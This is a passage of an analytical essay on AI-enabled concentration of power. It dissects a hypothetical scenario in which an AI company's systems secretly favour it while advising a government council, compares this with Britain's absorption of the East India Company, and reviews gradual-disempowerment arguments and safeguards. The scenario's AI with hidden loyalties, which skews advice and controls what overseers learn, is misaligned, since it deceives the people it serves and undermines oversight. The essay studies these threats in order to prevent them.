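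In this scenario, the American economy has tripled by 2035. The two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and decide what information its other members receive. The executives could seize power openly, but their influence over the council makes that unnecessary.

Project Fortress is much like the government project that Aschenbrenner predicted, except that he expected the state to end up in charge. Removing the steps one at a time can show which of them produce the different ending.

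| Step | Does the ending depend on it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research in 2029 | Partly | Apex might gain a lead in some other way |
| Apex stays well ahead | Yes | Equally capable rivals could replace it or detect the bias |
| The government merges all AI projects | Partly | Ordinary contracts could also bring Apex inside the state |
| Apex supplies the council's systems | Yes | With three of nine seats, it cannot win a vote alone |
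| Those systems secretly favour Apex | Yes | The other six members could object to open favouritism |
| AI companies pay most taxes | Only for how long it lasts | The public loses a means of fighting back |
| The economy triples | No | Apex could control the council in a slower economy too |

The three essential steps are not equally plausible. Governments already accept a single supplier when they have no good alternative, as Ukraine did with Starlink. A lasting lead is more doubtful, since several AI companies still compete closely, and even in the story Apex's rivals are only months behind. 80,000 Hours thinks a lead could last if AI research were automated and the first company to do it pulled far enough ahead. The secret bias is the most speculative step. 80,000 Hours says only that it "may become possible" to build AI systems with hidden loyalties, which they might then pass on to later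 systems they help train.

If the three steps were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all three happening would be 12.5 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 51 per cent. Details such as the dates make this exact story even less likely, but they don't make company rule less likely, because it could come about in other ways. One is growth. A company that produces 1 per cent of the world's output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent, would produce half of all output after about 20 years and 99 per cent after about 40. No large company has grown at anything like that rate for so long, and 80,000 Hours accepts that many complications make this path less likely.

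### How Britain absorbed the East India Company

A company has ruled a large territory before, and a state eventually took control from it. On 31 December 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, who formed the East India Company, a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Later charters allowed the company to keep troops and, from 1661, to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers.

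The East India Company also bought influence at home. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had spent nearly 90,000 pounds in a single year on gifts to powerful people. Before the revolution of 1688, it had rarely spent more than 1,200 pounds a year. The House of Commons impeached the Duke of Leeds, a leading minister, over a bribe, but he never stood trial.

In 1757 the East India Company's army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, expected this to bring in about 1.65 million pounds a year after costs. The British state wanted a share, and in 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury 400,000 pounds a year. Historians estimate that nearly a quarter of members of Parliament owned Company stock around this time, so many of the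 people who could have restrained the Company stood to lose money if they did.

The harvest in Bengal failed in 1769, and a famine followed. Warren Hastings, who became governor soon afterwards, believed that at least a third of the population had died. That would be roughly 10 million people, though some modern historians think the number was much lower. Hastings also reported that the East India Company had collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

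The Company ran into financial trouble in 1772 and asked the government for help. Parliament lent it 1.4 million pounds and in 1773 passed the first law that gave the state some control over how it governed India. A law of 1784 put ministers in charge of supervising the Company. It lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813, and an act of 1833 ended its trading altogether, though it kept its shareholders and continued to govern. By 1857 it had well over 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. Many of the Indian soldiers mutinied that year, and the rebellion spread across much of northern India. The next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories and army to the Crown.

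A state can absorb a company-state, but Britain took 93 years to do so after the East India Company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Britain also had advantages that a government might lack against an AI company. The Company's directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, and it relied on the Royal Navy. Its charter also expired regularly, so Parliament had to decide whether to renew it in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853. Critics could therefore challenge the Company at each renewal without waiting for a scandal.

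When a state takes power from a company, the people the company ruled may only get a new ruler. The Crown's takeover of India from the East India Company reversed little for Indians. They had no more say over the Crown than over the Company, and India became independent only in 1947. Their taxes also paid the Company's shareholders a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 per cent until 1874.

### Why advanced AI might break the pattern

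The East India Company lost India after its own soldiers turned against it. Rulers and firms have always depended on soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Several writers argue that AI could end this dependence, and that nobody could then force a dominant company or government to give up its power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI improves slowly and no AI system ever plots against anyone. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that these institutions serve people largely because they need people in order to function. Around 60 per cent of American GDP goes to workers, who spend much of it as consumers, so companies have reason to make what people want. If AI did the work, most of that money would by default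 go elsewhere.

States similarly depend on citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has reason to build schools, and one that needs loyal soldiers cannot treat their families too badly. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

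If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on workers, a general strike that halves those taxes costs it 40 per cent of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies came to pay 90 per cent of all taxes and workers only 10, the same strike would cost the government 5 per cent. A threat by the companies to leave would be far more serious than before, so the structural power that workers lost would pass to whoever owned the AI.

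*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) likewise compares a society run on AI with states that live off natural resources. It describes "pyramid replacement", in which companies first stop hiring junior staff and then lay off people at higher and higher levels. Powerful people would have less reason to invest in everyone else, and those outside the elite would have no way to rise into it. An earlier essay by Drago with the same title quotes Laine's summary that this would make "existing powers more effective and entrenched".

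The same change would remove a restraint inside companies. 80,000 Hours notes that it takes about 1.5 million people to run Amazon, and that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A leader who needs that many people has to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. OpenAI's employees used this kind of influence to stop a political donation its president had planned. AI systems doing the same work might not object, and if they did, the company could retrain them.

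Even the most powerful rulers have so far lost power in one of three ways: their subjects overthrew them, they died, or a rival defeated them. 80,000 Hours argues that advanced AI could block all three. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the fighting. A government run by AI could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. And if one power dominated the world, no rival would be left to defeat it. This last condition is the hardest to meet, since no one has ever ruled the whole world.

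*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier (2025), adds that a state can fail its citizens by being too weak as well as too strong. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor by giving the government extraordinary powers of surveillance, or by strengthening companies and other private groups until the government can no longer make them obey. RAND's *Authoritarian Advantage* resembles the first danger and *The Wild Frontier* the second. A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

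### Whether people would really lose their influence

These arguments depend on AI replacing most human work, which may take a very long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts such as Kulveit's and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Experts are also unsure about the pace. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047, but when asked about all occupations, they gave the same chance by 2116. The two questions are similar, so neither date seems reliable when they are 69 years apart. But people could lose much of their bargaining power well before machines can do everything, as in the example of the general strike, where workers still pay a tenth of all taxes.

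Another objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each step would look attractive. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that refuses to automate its army may fall behind its rivals. People and organisations that resisted would gradually lose influence to those that did not. As with pausing AI development, competitors could avoid this by agreeing on rules that bind them all. 80,000 Hours points out that nearly everyone, including most powerful people, would lose if a tiny group took control, so they have a strong shared reason to prevent it.

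Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Governments can restrain companies and voters can restrain governments, but companies can also shape laws and public attitudes. The tobacco industry used its wealth to do this, and a company made rich by AI could do the same. Checks and balances therefore help only while at least one institution still answers to the public.

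If AI makes a country rich, its government could tax the companies and pay everyone an income, or give everyone shares. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could then keep considerable wealth while losing influence over how the economy develops. But people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Redistribution would solve poverty but leave people more exposed to whoever controls the payments. Shares that the government cannot take back would be safer, if the courts remained strong enough to protect them.

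Pensioners seem to be a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, because they vote and because younger people care about them and expect to grow old. People can therefore keep political influence without being economically useful. However, pensioners share interests with workers and soldiers, whom the government still needs. No country has yet tested whether elections would protect people if the government needed almost none of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections would continue but matter less, as politicians came to rely on AI to write laws and advise them on which to pass. Their argument shows that democracy would lose one of its supports, but not that the others would fail.

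The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive easy money if they come first. But Norway still needs its people as workers and soldiers, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would survive without that need. An oil field also stays valuable without much effort from its owner, whereas an AI company has to spend heavily to keep up because its competitors' next models can make its own obsolete. This makes it harder for one company to hold on to the profits, but it wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power, because fierce competition to supply AI labour would push human wages even lower.

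History also gives reason to doubt that being needed protected people as well as these writers suggest. The East India Company needed Bengal's farmers to pay taxes, and it kept collecting during and after a famine. Being needed can harm people who can't refuse or leave, as the rubber concessions in the Congo also showed. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies committed atrocities, but argue that a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. In Bengal that took several generations. A ruler who needed nobody would have no reason to force people to work, and 80,000 Hours adds that one whose position was completely secure would have less reason to silence critics. But such a ruler would also have no practical reason to feed people.

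Finally, some people might accept concentrated power in return for safety. A single developer would not have to cut corners to beat competitors, and fewer people would have access to technology that could help them make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously but warns that the struggle to become that developer could be extremely dangerous, since each competitor would fear losing permanently. RAND's *Mushroom Cloud Computing* describes a scenario in which China considers war because it expects never to catch up. A benevolent monopoly would also have to remain benevolent, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

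### Keeping a way back

If the danger is that people lose the power to refuse, the most useful safeguards preserve that power. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss first, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the share of GDP that goes to AI rather than to workers or other capital. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies would gain by getting around them and countries that adopted them might fall behind. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process altogether.

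80,000 Hours concentrates on the takeover itself. It suggests that independent auditors check AI models for hidden loyalties, that developers train their systems to obey the law instead of an individual, and that Congress and auditors get access to the most capable models when these are too dangerous to release. Each measure addresses a step the Apex story depends on. If the council's other members could have consulted an equally capable system from another company, they could have compared its advice on the merger with Apex's. Building data centres in several democracies would also make it harder for one government to control all the computing power. These measures are far easier than undoing a takeover, but people in power could remove them once they became inconvenient, so they work best when several institutions must agree to their removal.

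The East India Company's charter suggests one more safeguard: giving private powers an expiry date. A government could limit any contract for running its essential systems to a few years and require a legislative vote to renew it. The company would then have to win support to keep its position, a burden that normally falls on critics who want to remove it. Renewal would still become a formality if no other supplier could take over, or if legislators owned the company's shares, as they did in the 1770s. The contract length also has to match the speed of the technology. Apex gains its hold on the government in six years, so if it had received a twenty-year charter in 2029, the government could not have refused renewal until 2049.
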